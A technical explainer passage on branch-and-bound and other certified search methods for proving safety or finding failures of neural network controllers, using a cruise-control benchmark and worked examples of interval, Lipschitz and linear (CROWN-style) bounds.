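# Branch-and-bound and other certified search for failures of learned agents

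## The question certified search answers

Certified search is a family of methods for finding the worst thing a learned agent can do under stated conditions and proving that nothing worse can happen. It produces a concrete failure, a mathematical proof that no failure exists, or lower and upper bounds on the worst case, whereas an ordinary test only records how particular runs went. Among learned agents, researchers have applied it mostly to small neural networks that control cars, aircraft and robots, because equations describe their surroundings well enough to reason about.

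The main certified search method is branch-and-bound, which divides the possible cases into regions and discards each region it can prove harmless. Land and Doig published it in 1960 as a general optimisation technique. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) recast neural network verification as a search for a global minimum and showed that several existing verification methods were forms of branch-and-bound.

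The policy is the function, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to its action. The environment is whatever else determines what happens next, such as the physics, random noise and other agents. The policy and environment form a closed loop because each action affects the next observation. The constraint set X contains every case that counts: the starting states, the disturbances and the moves open to an opponent. A specification states precisely what the agent must or must not do in all of those cases.

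### A braking car

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition in which research groups run their verification tools on shared benchmarks. One of the benchmarks is an adaptive cruise control system. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe two cars in one lane, both driving safely, when the lead car suddenly slows down. A neural network sets the acceleration of the car behind, which the field calls the ego car. At the moment of braking the two cars may be anywhere in these ranges:

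| Quantity | Range at the start |
|---|---|
| Position of the lead car | 90 to 110 m |
| Speed of the lead car | 32 to 32.2 m/s |
| Position of the ego car | 10 to 11 m |
| Speed of the ego car | 30 to 30.2 m/s |
| Acceleration of both cars | 0 |

The lead driver commands an acceleration of −2 m/s² throughout. In both cars, the actual acceleration a lags the commanded acceleration c by about half a second. It changes at the rate −2a + 2c − 0.0001v², where v is the car's speed and the last term is air drag. Ten times a second, the network receives five numbers (the set speed of 30 m/s, the desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the ego car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed) and returns a new command. It makes 50 decisions in the 5 seconds under study.

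The specification requires the distance D between the cars to stay at or above 10 + 1.4v, where v is the ego car's speed. This is much stricter than avoiding a collision, which is how Sasaki and colleagues introduce the question. At 30 m/s the safe distance is 52 metres, so a car can violate the specification while still far from crashing.

The policy has five layers of 20 units each, which *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) specifies are rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a bias. It outputs this total if it is positive and zero otherwise, or max(0, w·x + b). The first layer takes the network's inputs, each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it, and a last weighted sum gives the commanded acceleration. Training adjusts the weights and biases, of which a network this size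 has about 1,800. For a given input, each unit is either on, meaning its total is positive, or off. For any one pattern of on and off units, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula. But the 100 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible patterns, and a small change in the distance or the speed may switch the network from one to another. Finding the minimum of such a function is in general NP-hard, as *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out, so every known method can need exponentially more time as the network grows.

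### From yes or no to a minimum

"Does the car always keep its distance?" has a yes-or-no answer, and a yes-or-no answer gives a search nothing to follow. A number works better. Let x stand for one case, here the four starting values that may vary, and let the safety margin be the least distance to spare at any moment of the run that starts from x:

m(x) = the minimum, over 0 ≤ t ≤ 5 seconds, of D(t) − (10 + 1.4·v(t)).

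The margin is in metres. It is at least 0 when the run satisfies the specification and negative when the run violates it. The benchmark has no random disturbances, so the four starting values settle everything that follows and m(x) is an ordinary function of four numbers, though nobody could write it out in a useful form: it contains fifty copies of the network, each feeding the next through the equations of motion. The task is to find

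m* = the minimum of m(x) over all x in X,

and the specification holds exactly when m* ≥ 0.

Cruise control is a convenient case because its requirement is already an inequality between two distances. A margin can also be defined for requirements such as "reach the goal within ten seconds and never enter this zone", but this takes more work. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that extend over time. Its "robustness" function measures how far a run satisfies or violates a formula.

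A disturbance or an opponent adds numbers to x but doesn't otherwise change the problem. Suppose the lead driver could choose how hard to brake at each tenth of a second, anywhere between 0 and −2 m/s². Each case would then have 50 more numbers, for a total of 54, and m* would be the margin under the worst allowed braking pattern.

The minimum depends on the policy, the environment model and the constraint set together, so a reader learns very little from "the controller was verified" without knowing the model and constraints used. In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied an older version of the same problem, with a cruise control network of the same size in a harder scenario. The lead car braked with a command of −5 m/s², and the cars started close enough that the ego car could have as little as 6 metres to spare. With air drag left out of the equations and time divided into steps,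 their tool proved the car safe when the lead car's starting speed was between 27 and 30 m/s, and reported it unsafe for speeds from 24 to 27 m/s. When they restored the small drag term and treated time as continuous, the tool reported the car unsafe over the whole range from 24 to 30 m/s. Tran and colleagues call this surprising and attribute it to the network having been trained on the drag-free model.

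### Proof, counterexample or interval

A search bounds m* from above and below. The margin of any single case in X is an upper bound, because the minimum over X cannot exceed it. The worst concrete case found so far is the incumbent, and its margin is the current upper bound, U. The search also needs a certified lower bound, L, which is proved to be no greater than the smallest margin in X. Therefore L ≤ m* ≤ U, and the difference U − L is the gap.

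Both bounds for the braking car can be worked out roughly by hand. In one case, the lead car starts at 90 m and the ego car starts at 11 m, moving at 30.2 m/s. The distance between them is 79 m and the safe distance is 52.3 m, so the initial margin is 26.7 m. The margin of the whole run cannot be larger than that, which gives U = 26.7 without running the network.

A lower bound takes an argument that covers every case. Suppose someone proves that the network never commands more than 0.8 m/s² in any state that the two cars can reach. Forget everything else about the network and let the ego car accelerate as hard as that cap permits. In 5 seconds it gains at most 3.6 m/s and covers at most 159 m, while the lead car, braking from 32 m/s, still covers 139 m. From the closest possible start this leaves 59 m between the cars, against a safe distance of a little over 57 m. To one decimal place L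 = 1.5, and the specification is proved for infinitely many starting states without a single simulation. (The 0.8 is a supposition for the sake of the example. Proving a cap of this kind on a real network is where the work lies.)

Now suppose the best provable cap is 1.0 m/s². The same arithmetic gives L = −1.8, so the minimum lies between −1.8 and 26.7, and these bounds don't settle whether the car is safe. It may be safe, since the network may never command anything close to 1.0 m/s², or there may be a failure that nobody has found.

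So there are three ways for a search to end:

- If L ≥ 0, the specification holds in every case. This is a proof, and the gap need not be small: in the example with the lower cap it is still about 25 metres.
- If U < 0, the incumbent is a counterexample, a concrete case in which the real system violates the specification.
- If L < 0 ≤ U, the question is open, and the result is the interval from L to U.

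*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) names these outcomes Verified, Counterexample and Unknown, and the competition reports use nearly the same terms. A user who wants to know how bad the worst case is, not just whether it is a failure, has to continue the search until the gap between the upper and lower bounds is small.

A counterexample must be a run of the real system. The lower bound above came from an imaginary car that accelerates at its cap for five seconds. With a cap of 1.0, that car breaks the safe distance, but its run is not a counterexample because the network may never drive like that. Even an ordinary simulation can mislead, since small numerical errors might make a near miss look like a violation. CORA, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, starts by simulating random runs. When one violates the specification, CORA checks that run again with rigorous methods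 before reporting a failure.

A search method is sound if it never claims to have proved a false specification. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses nearly the same definitions, but its definition of soundness also requires counterexamples to be genuine. Soundness is essential because an unsound proof gives no more assurance than a test. Completeness is often unattainable when a policy acts in a loop. The tool of Tran and colleagues can do an exact analysis, both sound and complete, when the cars obey linear equations in discrete time. The drag term makes the equations nonlinear, so the tool uses a sound approximation instead. If the approximation yields no proof, the tool runs 1,000 random simulations and returns "unknown" if none of them fails.

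It is easy to read "unknown" as "probably unsafe", and that is a mistake. Akinwande and colleagues warn against it for their own method, which checks a set of states larger than the set the system can really reach. The 2026 competition has a plain instance: CORA returned "unknown" on one controller for a double pendulum, and two other tools proved the same controller safe. (On the braking car all four tools found a proof.)

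### Why testing cannot supply the proof

Testing is cheap and works on systems of any size, so it is fair to ask whether enough of it would do. Suppose that failures fill one millionth of the constraint set, and that someone draws a million cases at random, independently and evenly over X, and runs them all. Each test misses the failures with probability 1 − 10⁻⁶. All of them miss with probability

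(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37.

A million tests will therefore find no failure more than a third of the time, even though the system can fail. Three million tests reduce that chance to about 5 per cent and ten million to about 0.005 per cent, but no number of random tests reduces it to zero. If a million tests find no failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that failures fill less than about three millionths of X. That is good enough for many purposes. But it only limits how common failures are when cases are drawn in one particular way, and an opponent looking for a failure does not draw cases at random.

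A region of failures that fills only a millionth of the space can also be wider than that fraction suggests. In the benchmark with four ranges, it could be a corner that covers about 1/32 of each range. In the version with 54 numbers, a block of failures could cover 77 per cent of every range and still fill only about a millionth of the space, because 0.77⁵⁴ is about 10⁻⁶. A failure in such a block requires only that every number take a moderately unlucky value at once.

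Testing on a regular grid has the same problem. Trying a hundred values for each of the four starting quantities takes a hundred million runs, which still don't show what happens between the grid points. To turn these runs into a proof, someone would also have to prove a limit on how much m(x) can change from one grid point to the next. Together with the runs, that limit would give a certified lower bound for every cell of the grid, but more runs can't establish the limit itself.

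Gradient attacks and trained adversaries find failures that random testing misses. A gradient attack computes how m(x) changes with each part of x and moves step by step towards lower margins. A trained adversary is a second learned agent that earns reward when the first one fails. Both methods affect only U, because they return only concrete cases. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) also notes that gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach the global minimum.

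## How branch-and-bound works and what it needs from its bounds

Testing can only lower U, so a proof requires raising L. A single argument applied to the whole constraint set usually gives a bound too weak for a proof, but the same argument applied to a small part of the set often gives a much tighter one. Branch-and-bound therefore splits the set into regions, bounds each one separately, and further splits any region whose bound is still too low.

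Cook (2012), in a history of branch-and-bound, finds its ingredients in a 1957 paper by Harry Markowitz and Alan Manne, who left users to judge how to combine them. Land and Doig's *An Automatic Method of Solving Discrete Programming Problems* (1960) gave rules for combining them in linear optimisation problems where some variables must be whole numbers. Lawler and Wood's survey *Branch-and-Bound Methods* (1966) also lists applications to the travelling-salesman problem and to nonconvex functions, which may have many local minima. A neural policy's safety margin is usually nonconvex.

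### The algorithm

L(R) denotes a certified lower bound on the margin in a region R. The search keeps a list of open regions, initially only X, and the incumbent's margin U, initially infinity.

1. Choose a region R and take it off the list.
2. Bound it by computing L(R).
3. Test a point in it, for instance the centre. If the margin there is below U, that case becomes the incumbent.
4. Prune or split. If L(R) meets the pruning rule, discard R. Otherwise cut R in half across its longest side and put both halves on the list.
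5. Stop if the list is empty, if the question was yes-or-no and U < 0, or if time has run out. Otherwise return to step 1.

The pruning rule depends on what the user wants to know:

- For a yes-or-no question, discard R if L(R) ≥ 0, because no case in R can fail.
- For the worst value to within a tolerance ε, discard R if L(R) ≥ U − ε, because no case in R can be worse than the incumbent by more than ε.

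Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) turn the worst-value search into the yes-or-no search by starting the incumbent at 0 instead of infinity, in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. If time runs out, the lowest bound over all regions, open and pruned, is still a certified lower bound on m*, and the result is the interval from that bound to U. A half that the search has not yet bounded keeps its parent's bound.

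Step 1 allows any choice of region. Boyd, Ghosh and Magnani (2003), in *Branch and Bound Methods*, choose the region with the lowest bound, since L cannot rise until that region is split. They stress that this is a heuristic. When the specification holds and the question is yes-or-no, the order doesn't affect the total work, because every region with a negative bound must eventually be split. The order matters when there is a failure to find, or when a good incumbent would allow earlier pruning.

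### Why the answer is correct

Cutting a region in half loses no cases, so each x in X is always in either an open region or a pruned one. Once no open regions remain, each x is in some pruned region R. Under the yes-or-no rule, m(x) ≥ L(R) ≥ 0, which proves that m(x) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

Under the worst-value rule, let U_R be the incumbent's margin at the moment the search discarded R. The incumbent's margin never goes up, so its final value U is no greater than U_R, and

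m(x) ≥ L(R) ≥ U_R − ε ≥ U − ε.

This holds for every x, and U is the margin of a real case, so U − ε ≤ m* ≤ U.

This argument holds as long as L(R) never exceeds the true minimum in R. The search order, the side to cut and the points to test can all come from guesswork, because a bad guess wastes time but can't produce a false proof. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* trains a second neural network to choose the splits, which roughly halved both the number of branches and the running time compared with the best hand-designed rule.

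Boyd and colleagues' condition for the search to finish is that the difference between the upper and lower bounds on a region shrinks to zero as the region does. Then for any ε there is a size δ such that, in any region smaller than δ, the margin at the tested point is within ε of L(R). Since U is no greater than that margin, L(R) ≥ U − ε and the search prunes the region. It therefore never splits a region smaller than δ, so it creates only finitely many regions. Cutting across the longest side matters because it stops the regions from becoming long slivers that are small in only one direction.

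The yes-or-no search finishes if m* is positive, because small enough regions all get bounds above zero. It also finishes if m* is negative and m is continuous, provided it doesn't neglect any open region, because some tested point eventually lands on a failure. But if m* is exactly 0, the search may never finish, because the bounds near the minimum may approach zero from below without reaching it. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) avoids this by reporting success once the gap is below a small tolerance, 10⁻⁶ in its experiments. Success then means m ≥ −10⁻⁶, which is slightly weaker than m ≥ 0.

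### A quadratic worked by hand

Take a margin that depends on one number,

m(x) = x² − 0.5x + 0.1 for x between 0 and 1,

and suppose we want to prove that it is never negative. Its true minimum is 0.0375, at x = 0.25, but the search doesn't know that. For bounds it uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number by a range and works out the range of every operation. On [0, 1] the term x² is at least 0 and the term −0.5x is at least −0.5, so the sum is at least 0 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4.

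That bound is poor because it takes x = 0 in one term and x = 1 in the other. On a general interval [a, b] with a ≥ 0, the bound is a² − 0.5b + 0.1, which equals m(a) − 0.5(b − a): the margin at the left end minus half the width. Halving the width halves the penalty. The search goes as follows:

| Width of regions | Regions bounded | Lowest bound | Pruned | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 1 |
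| 1/2 | 2 | −0.15 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 4 | −0.0875 | 1 | 3 |
| 1/8 | 6 | −0.025 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/16 | 6 | 0.00625 | 6 | 0 |

The proof takes 19 regions. Ten of them are leaves, meaning regions the search pruned instead of splitting, and together they cover the whole interval. The search pruned [0.75, 1], where the margin is large, as a single region, and split down to sixteenths only between 0.125 and 0.5. A uniform grid of sixteenths would have needed 16 cells.

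The same function can be written as (x − 0.25)² + 0.0375. Over [0, 1], x − 0.25 runs from −0.25 to 0.75, so its square is at least 0 and interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.0375. This bound is the exact minimum, and it proves the claim on the root region without any splitting. The bound is tighter because x now occurs only once, so interval arithmetic can no longer use two different values of x at the same time. Completing the square isn't possible for a neural network, but bounding methods that track how the same input enters in several places get part of the same benefit.

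### What pruning needs

Validity is the one property of a bound that the search can't do without. Suppose we bound the margin on each interval by the smaller of its values at the two ends. This takes little computation and is often close to the true minimum, but it isn't always a valid lower bound. For the margin x² − 0.5x + 0.05 on [0, 1], the values at the ends are 0.05 and 0.55, so the search would prune the root and return a false proof, even though the margin is −0.0125 at x = 0.25.

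A bound should also not loosen when the search splits a region. The minimum over half a region can't be lower than the minimum over the whole, yet some methods return a smaller number for the half. The proofs remain sound, but L can fall after a split, leaving a wider interval despite the extra work. The search can prevent this with almost no extra computation by using the parent's bound for a half whenever that bound is higher, since whatever holds throughout the parent also holds in each half. Interval arithmetic doesn't need this step, and neither do the convex relaxations that Boyd and colleagues describe for problems with 0-or-1 variables, where fixing a variable only adds a constraint.

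Splitting is worthwhile when the bounds converge to the true value as the regions shrink. In the braking-car example, they don't converge if the cap on the network's commands stays fixed. With a cap of 1.0 m/s², the bound was −1.8, and it came from the corner of the constraint set where the cars start closest together and the ego car is fastest. However finely the tool splits the starting ranges, some region still contains that corner, and its bound is still −1.8 as long as the cap stays at 1.0. The search would run out of time and return "unknown", even if the car were safe. To make progress, the tool has to compute a new cap for each region from the states that the cars can reach from there.

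Bounds also need to be fast to compute. The running time is the number of regions multiplied by the time per region, and tighter bounds generally take longer. A bound that takes a millisecond and needs a million regions takes about 17 minutes in total, while one that takes a tenth of a second and needs a thousand regions takes 100 seconds. The exact minimum is the tightest possible bound and would always finish the search at the root, but computing it amounts to solving the original problem. Bounds that are too slow don't make the results wrong, but the search may stop with most of its regions still open.

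### Lipschitz bounds and the price of dimension

A bound that meets most of these requirements needs only one number besides the simulations. A function is Lipschitz with constant K if

|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ K · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

In words, moving a distance d changes the margin by at most K·d. Here the distance is the maximum norm, the largest difference in any single coordinate. If a region has centre c and its longest side is w, every point in it lies within w/2 of the centre, so

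L(R) = m(c) − K·w/2

is a certified lower bound. This is the limit on change between grid points that a grid of tests needs before it can count as a proof. It costs one simulation per region, and the penalty vanishes as regions shrink.

The bound can loosen after a split, though. On the unit square with K = 10, the penalty is 5. If the square is cut in half, each half still has a side of length 1, so the penalty is still 5, but the centre has moved by 0.25 to a point where the margin may be 2.5 lower. The half's own bound can therefore be 2.5 worse than its parent's, and inheriting the parent's bound avoids this loss.

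The larger problem is the number of regions. Suppose K = 10 and the margin is 0.5 everywhere on the unit cube. A cell passes if 10·w/2 ≤ 0.5, that is, if its side is at most 0.1. A uniform grid then needs 10 cells per side:

- in 2 dimensions, 100 cells;
- in 12 dimensions, 10¹² cells, or about 32 years at a millisecond each.

A grid for the braking problem with 54 numbers would need 10⁵⁴ cells. Branch-and-bound does worse than the grid in this example, because no part of the cube has a margin large enough for a bigger cell. Cells with a side of 1/8 are too large, and halving them gives a side of 1/16, so the search ends with 16 cells per side. Boyd and colleagues warn that their algorithm also reduces to a uniform grid in the worst case. Branch-and-bound saves work when the margin varies across the cube. With the same K, a region where the margin is at least 5 passes even if it is as large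 as the whole cube.

The constant K also has to be proved, and a loose K greatly increases the work. If the true constant is 10 but the best provable one is 100, the grid needs 100 cells per side instead of 10, which in 12 dimensions means 10²⁴ cells instead of 10¹². Some tools for policies that act over many steps also rely on Lipschitz constants and are just as sensitive to loose ones.

### Why boxes cluster around the minimum

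Bounds differ in how fast their error shrinks as the region gets smaller. A bound has convergence order p if its error on a region of width w is at most C·wᵖ for some constant C. Interval arithmetic and the Lipschitz bound have order 1, so halving the width halves this limit on the error. With order 2, halving the width divides the limit by four.

One way to get order 2 is to use the slope at the centre. In one dimension, with r for half the width and H for a limit on the second derivative of m, Taylor's theorem gives

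L(R) = m(c) − |m′(c)|·r − ½·H·r².

Wei and colleagues use the many-dimensional version. They call it a "first-order" bound because it uses the first derivative, and they call the Lipschitz bound "zeroth-order", although the convergence orders are 2 and 1 respectively. For a gap of δ in n dimensions, they prove that the number of boxes grows at worst like (1/δ)ⁿ with the Lipschitz bound and (1/δ)^(n/2) with the slope bound. Ignoring constants, these are 10¹² and 10⁶ when n = 4 and δ = 0.001.

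These are worst cases for the whole space. In practice, the boxes that are hard to prune gather near the minimum, where the margins are so close to the incumbent's that only a very accurate bound can separate them. This is called the cluster effect. Suppose the margin at distance r from the minimiser exceeds its minimum by about h·r², and the search already has the exact minimum as its incumbent. An order-1 bound can then prune a box of width w only where h·r² + ε is at least C·w, so every box within about √(C·w/h) of the minimiser survives. In n dimensions, that leaves about (C/(h·w))^(n/2) boxes, and the number keeps growing as the boxes shrink, until w is close to ε/C.

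With a second-order bound, the surviving boxes lie within about √(C/h)·w of the minimiser. That distance is a fixed number of box widths, so about the same number of boxes survives at every box size. This number is roughly (C/h)^(n/2), which may be only a few if C is small compared with h but can be enormous in many dimensions if C is large. A second-order bound therefore makes it possible to avoid clusters but doesn't guarantee it.

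The quadratic shows the difference. Give the search the exact minimum, 0.0375, as its incumbent from the start, and ask it to prove that nothing is lower by more than ε:

| Tolerance ε | Regions with interval arithmetic (order 1) | Regions with the slope bound (order 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 121 | 19 |
| 0.00001 | 1,427 | 31 |

Making the tolerance a hundred times finer multiplies the work by about twelve in the middle column and adds twelve regions in the right-hand column. Both searches started with the answer, so all of this work is spent proving it.

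Boyd and colleagues show a similarly slow finish on a control problem with five variables. The search pruned nothing for about the first 100 iterations. By iteration 1,000 it had pruned 82 per cent of the volume and the gap between the bounds was 0.0155, but it needed about a thousand more iterations to reduce the gap to 0.001. A large pruned volume therefore doesn't mean that little work is left.

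Convergence order describes how bounds behave only on small regions. On the whole interval [0, 1], the slope bound for the quadratic is −0.4, no better than interval arithmetic. Wei and colleagues therefore compute bounds of several orders and keep the highest, which is also valid. Order 1 can also be good enough when the margin rises linearly from its minimum, as it may at the edge of the constraint set or at a kink. The surviving boxes then lie within a distance of the minimum proportional to w, so they don't form a growing cluster. ReLU networks have many kinks, which also means that the slope bound doesn't apply to them directly. The network whose derivatives Wei and colleagues bound uses smooth activation functions.

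Their timings suggest that better bounds can make the search much faster. With four state variables, their method took 0.57 seconds on an ordinary processor to check whether a learned function stays positive outside a small ball around the target state. dReal, an established solver that uses no derivatives, had not finished the same check after an hour. The two programs differ in other ways, so convergence order can't explain the whole gap. Run time still rises steeply with the number of state variables. On a graphics processor, checking a harder condition, on how the function changes as the system moves, took 13 seconds with four state variables, about 8 minutes with six and 9.5 hours with eight.

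### Bounds learned from data

Tight bounds are slow to compute, so Vyas, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Bound*, train neural networks to predict them for graphical models, which are probability distributions over many linked variables. The task is to find the most probable values of the unknown variables when some are known. Because this is a maximisation, the search prunes with upper bounds instead of lower ones, and a bound is valid if it is at least as high as the true maximum. For each model, they used a classical method to compute good bounds for 20,000 partial assignments, which took 0.5 to 300 seconds each, and then trained a network that predicts a bound in milliseconds.

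The raw predictions are no use for pruning, since on one model only 47 per cent were valid bounds. Vyas and colleagues correct them by conformal calibration. They measure how far the predictions fall short on held-out examples, then add a correction large enough to cover a chosen fraction γ of the shortfalls. With γ = 0.999, practically all the bounds for that model were valid on test queries, but they were looser, with the average distance from the true value rising from 0.8 to 5 per cent.

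A bound of this kind makes each pruning decision right with some probability, and a search makes many decisions. In a yes-or-no search, a single failing case has been inside 41 nested regions after 40 cuts, and one invalid bound among the 41 can be enough to discard it. If each bound is wrong with probability 0.001, the chance of losing the failure may be as high as 4 per cent. This assumes that the 0.001 applies to the regions the search visits, but the guarantee holds for queries that resemble the calibration examples. Vyas and colleagues drew those examples at random, whereas a search selects its own queries. On one large model, with a target of 95 per cent, only 17 per cent of the bounds were valid on test queries. Vyas and colleagues call this consistent with the theory and point to small samples, but 83 per cent of the bounds were invalid when the target allows 5 per cent.

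Learned bounds can also loosen when a problem is split. An unconstrained network gave the smaller problem a worse bound than its parent in 849 of 3,000 pairs. Inheriting the parent's bound when it is tighter would prevent this, but it is risky because each learned bound may be invalid, and an invalid bound that is kept passes to every region below it. Vyas and colleagues instead built a network whose bounds can't loosen, and limited the calibration so that it couldn't undo this. This reduced coverage, which at γ = 0.999 fell on average from 100 to 67 per cent in the worst group of calibration examples.

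The constraint made the network's bounds less accurate but still improved the search. On one densely linked model, the bounds were off by an average of 8.3 per cent with the constraint and 1.6 per cent without it. After ten minutes, the search using the constrained network had found a solution 5.7 per cent better than the same search using a quickly computed classical bound, while the search using the unconstrained network had found one 34 per cent worse. These runs measured the quality of the solutions found, and none proved that a solution was optimal.

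A search that prunes with calibrated bounds is unsound in the strict sense. Vyas and colleagues point out that a search can use such bounds and remain exact if it never prunes with them. A verifier could therefore use the learned bounds to choose which region to open next, and prune only with a certified bound.

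## Computing bounds on the output of a neural network

A verifier has to compute its certified bounds from the network's weights. The basic task is to bound the output f of one fixed network over a box, a set in which each input has its own range. In the braking example, the cap on the car's acceleration command is such a bound, and a tool has to calculate it from the ranges of the network's five inputs. Methods for lower bounds are enough, because negating a lower bound on −f gives an upper bound on f.

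Most methods solve a relaxation, an easier problem that includes every behaviour of the original network. The relaxation's minimum is a certified lower bound because the relaxation includes the network's worst case. It also includes behaviours the network can't produce, which make the bound loose.

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to compare the methods:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

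The output f is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and stays there, so its true minimum is 0. The specification f ≥ −0.1 therefore holds with a margin of 0.1, but a certified lower bound below −0.1 doesn't prove it.

Verification papers call the units neurons. Here, z is a neuron's input (the weighted total including the bias), y is its output, and [l, u] is a range certain to contain z. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and y = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and y = 0. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, meaning it may be on or off depending on x. Both neurons in the example are unstable.

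### Interval propagation

The cheapest method applies interval arithmetic to the network one layer at a time, which gives every neuron a range. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its centre μ and its radius r. A layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

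where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so its output range runs from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u).

In the example, x has centre 0 and radius 1. The two neurons' inputs have centres 0 and −0.5, both with radius 1, so their ranges are [−1, 1] and [−1.5, 0.5]. Their outputs lie in [0, 1] and [0, 0.5]. The lowest first output minus the highest second output gives

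f ≥ 0 − 0.5 = −0.5,

which doesn't prove the specification. The first output is 0 only when x ≤ 0, and the second is 0.5 only when x = 1. Interval propagation combines them anyway, because it discards every relation between neurons. The same loss can occur again at each later layer, and Gowal and colleagues say that the bounds are often loose on arbitrary networks.

Computing these bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice. For the cruise controller, which has about 1,800 weights, that is fewer than 4,000 multiplications. Gowal and colleagues also show how to tighten the bounds somewhat, without extra computation, when a specification compares two outputs, for instance by requiring one to exceed the other. They subtract one output's weights from the other's and bound the difference directly. Bounding each output separately would ignore that both depend on the same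 neurons in the previous layer.

### Linear bounds and backward substitution

Linear bound propagation replaces the constant limits on a neuron's output with straight lines that depend on its input. The best-known version is CROWN, from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. For an unstable ReLU the lines are

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

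The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. It's valid for any α between 0 and 1, because αz ≤ z when z is positive and αz ≤ 0 when z is negative. For a stable neuron, both lines equal the neuron's output, so the method loses no precision there.

The calculation starts at the output and works back to the input:

1. Write the network's output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
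2. Replace each neuron's output by its lower line if its weight in the sum is positive and by its upper line if the weight is negative. The new expression can't exceed the old one.
3. Write each neuron's input as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and collect terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function a·x + b that never exceeds f(x).
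5. Minimise this function over the box by setting each input to the low end of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the high end if it is negative.

The method improves on interval propagation by collecting terms, which lets the effects of one input through different neurons cancel. For example, in ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1.5) on the same range, both neurons are always active, so the terms in x cancel and the lower bound is exactly 0.5. Interval propagation gives a lower bound of 1 − 2.5 = −1.5.

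In the main example, the first neuron has a positive weight, so the calculation uses its lower line, αx. The second has a negative weight and the range [−1.5, 0.5], so its upper line is 0.25(z + 1.5), or 0.25x + 0.25 in terms of x. Therefore

f(x) ≥ αx − (0.25x + 0.25) = (α − 0.25)x − 0.25,

and the minimum of the right-hand side over [−1, 1] is −0.25 − |α − 0.25|.

The result depends heavily on α. CROWN sets α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. For the first neuron u = |l| = 1, so α = 1 and the bound is −1, twice as far below zero as the interval bound. The area in this case is ½ whatever the slope, so minimising it doesn't favour any slope. The best slope depends on what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output, which a rule based on one neuron alone can't reflect. A tool can also compute the interval bound and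 keep the higher of the two.

The rule did better on larger networks. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. They measured the largest change to an image that each method could prove harmless to a classifier. CROWN's figure was up to 26 per cent larger, and its calculation took less than twice as long.

The method needs a range [l, u] for every hidden neuron before it can draw any lines. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that the simplest and tightest way to get these ranges is to run the same backward calculation on each hidden neuron as if it were the output. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, but every hidden neuron needs its own pass. Zhang and colleagues put the total time for m layers of n neurons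 on the order of m²n³. For five layers of 20 neurons, that is 200,000 operations, ignoring constants, which is trivial for a computer. Doubling the width of every layer multiplies the time by eight.

### Tuning the slopes

Since every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, a tool can search for the slopes that give the highest one. *Fast and Complete* (2020) does this with gradients, in a method that later work calls α-CROWN. The tool computes how the final bound changes with each slope, then adjusts the slopes to raise the bound. If a step takes a slope below 0 or above 1, the tool resets it to the limit it crossed.

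In the example, only the first neuron's slope matters for the lower bound. Starting from CROWN's choice and moving in steps of 0.25, the search goes as follows:

| Slope α | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1 |
| 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 |

At α = 0.25 the coefficient of x is zero, and changing the slope further would lower the bound, so the best bound is −0.25. Its error is half the interval method's, but the bound is still too loose to prove f ≥ −0.1.

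In a deep network the slopes of different layers multiply each other, and tuning them with gradient steps may not reach the best combination. The bound is then looser than it could be but still valid, so a tool can stop tuning whenever further steps would take more time than they save.

Each step repeats the bound calculation, so tuning takes roughly as much computation as running CROWN once per step. Tuning can also include the slopes used to find the ranges of hidden neurons, which improves every line drawn from those ranges. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) do this in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*. Every neuron would need two full sets of slopes, one for each end of its range, so they share the sets among all the neurons in a layer to save memory. *Fast and Complete* reports that branch-and-bound with tuned linear bounds, running on graphics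 processors, was up to five times as fast as earlier verifiers.

### The triangle relaxation

Back-substitution uses one lower line per neuron. A linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints, can impose the two extreme lower lines, α = 0 and α = 1, at the same time:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

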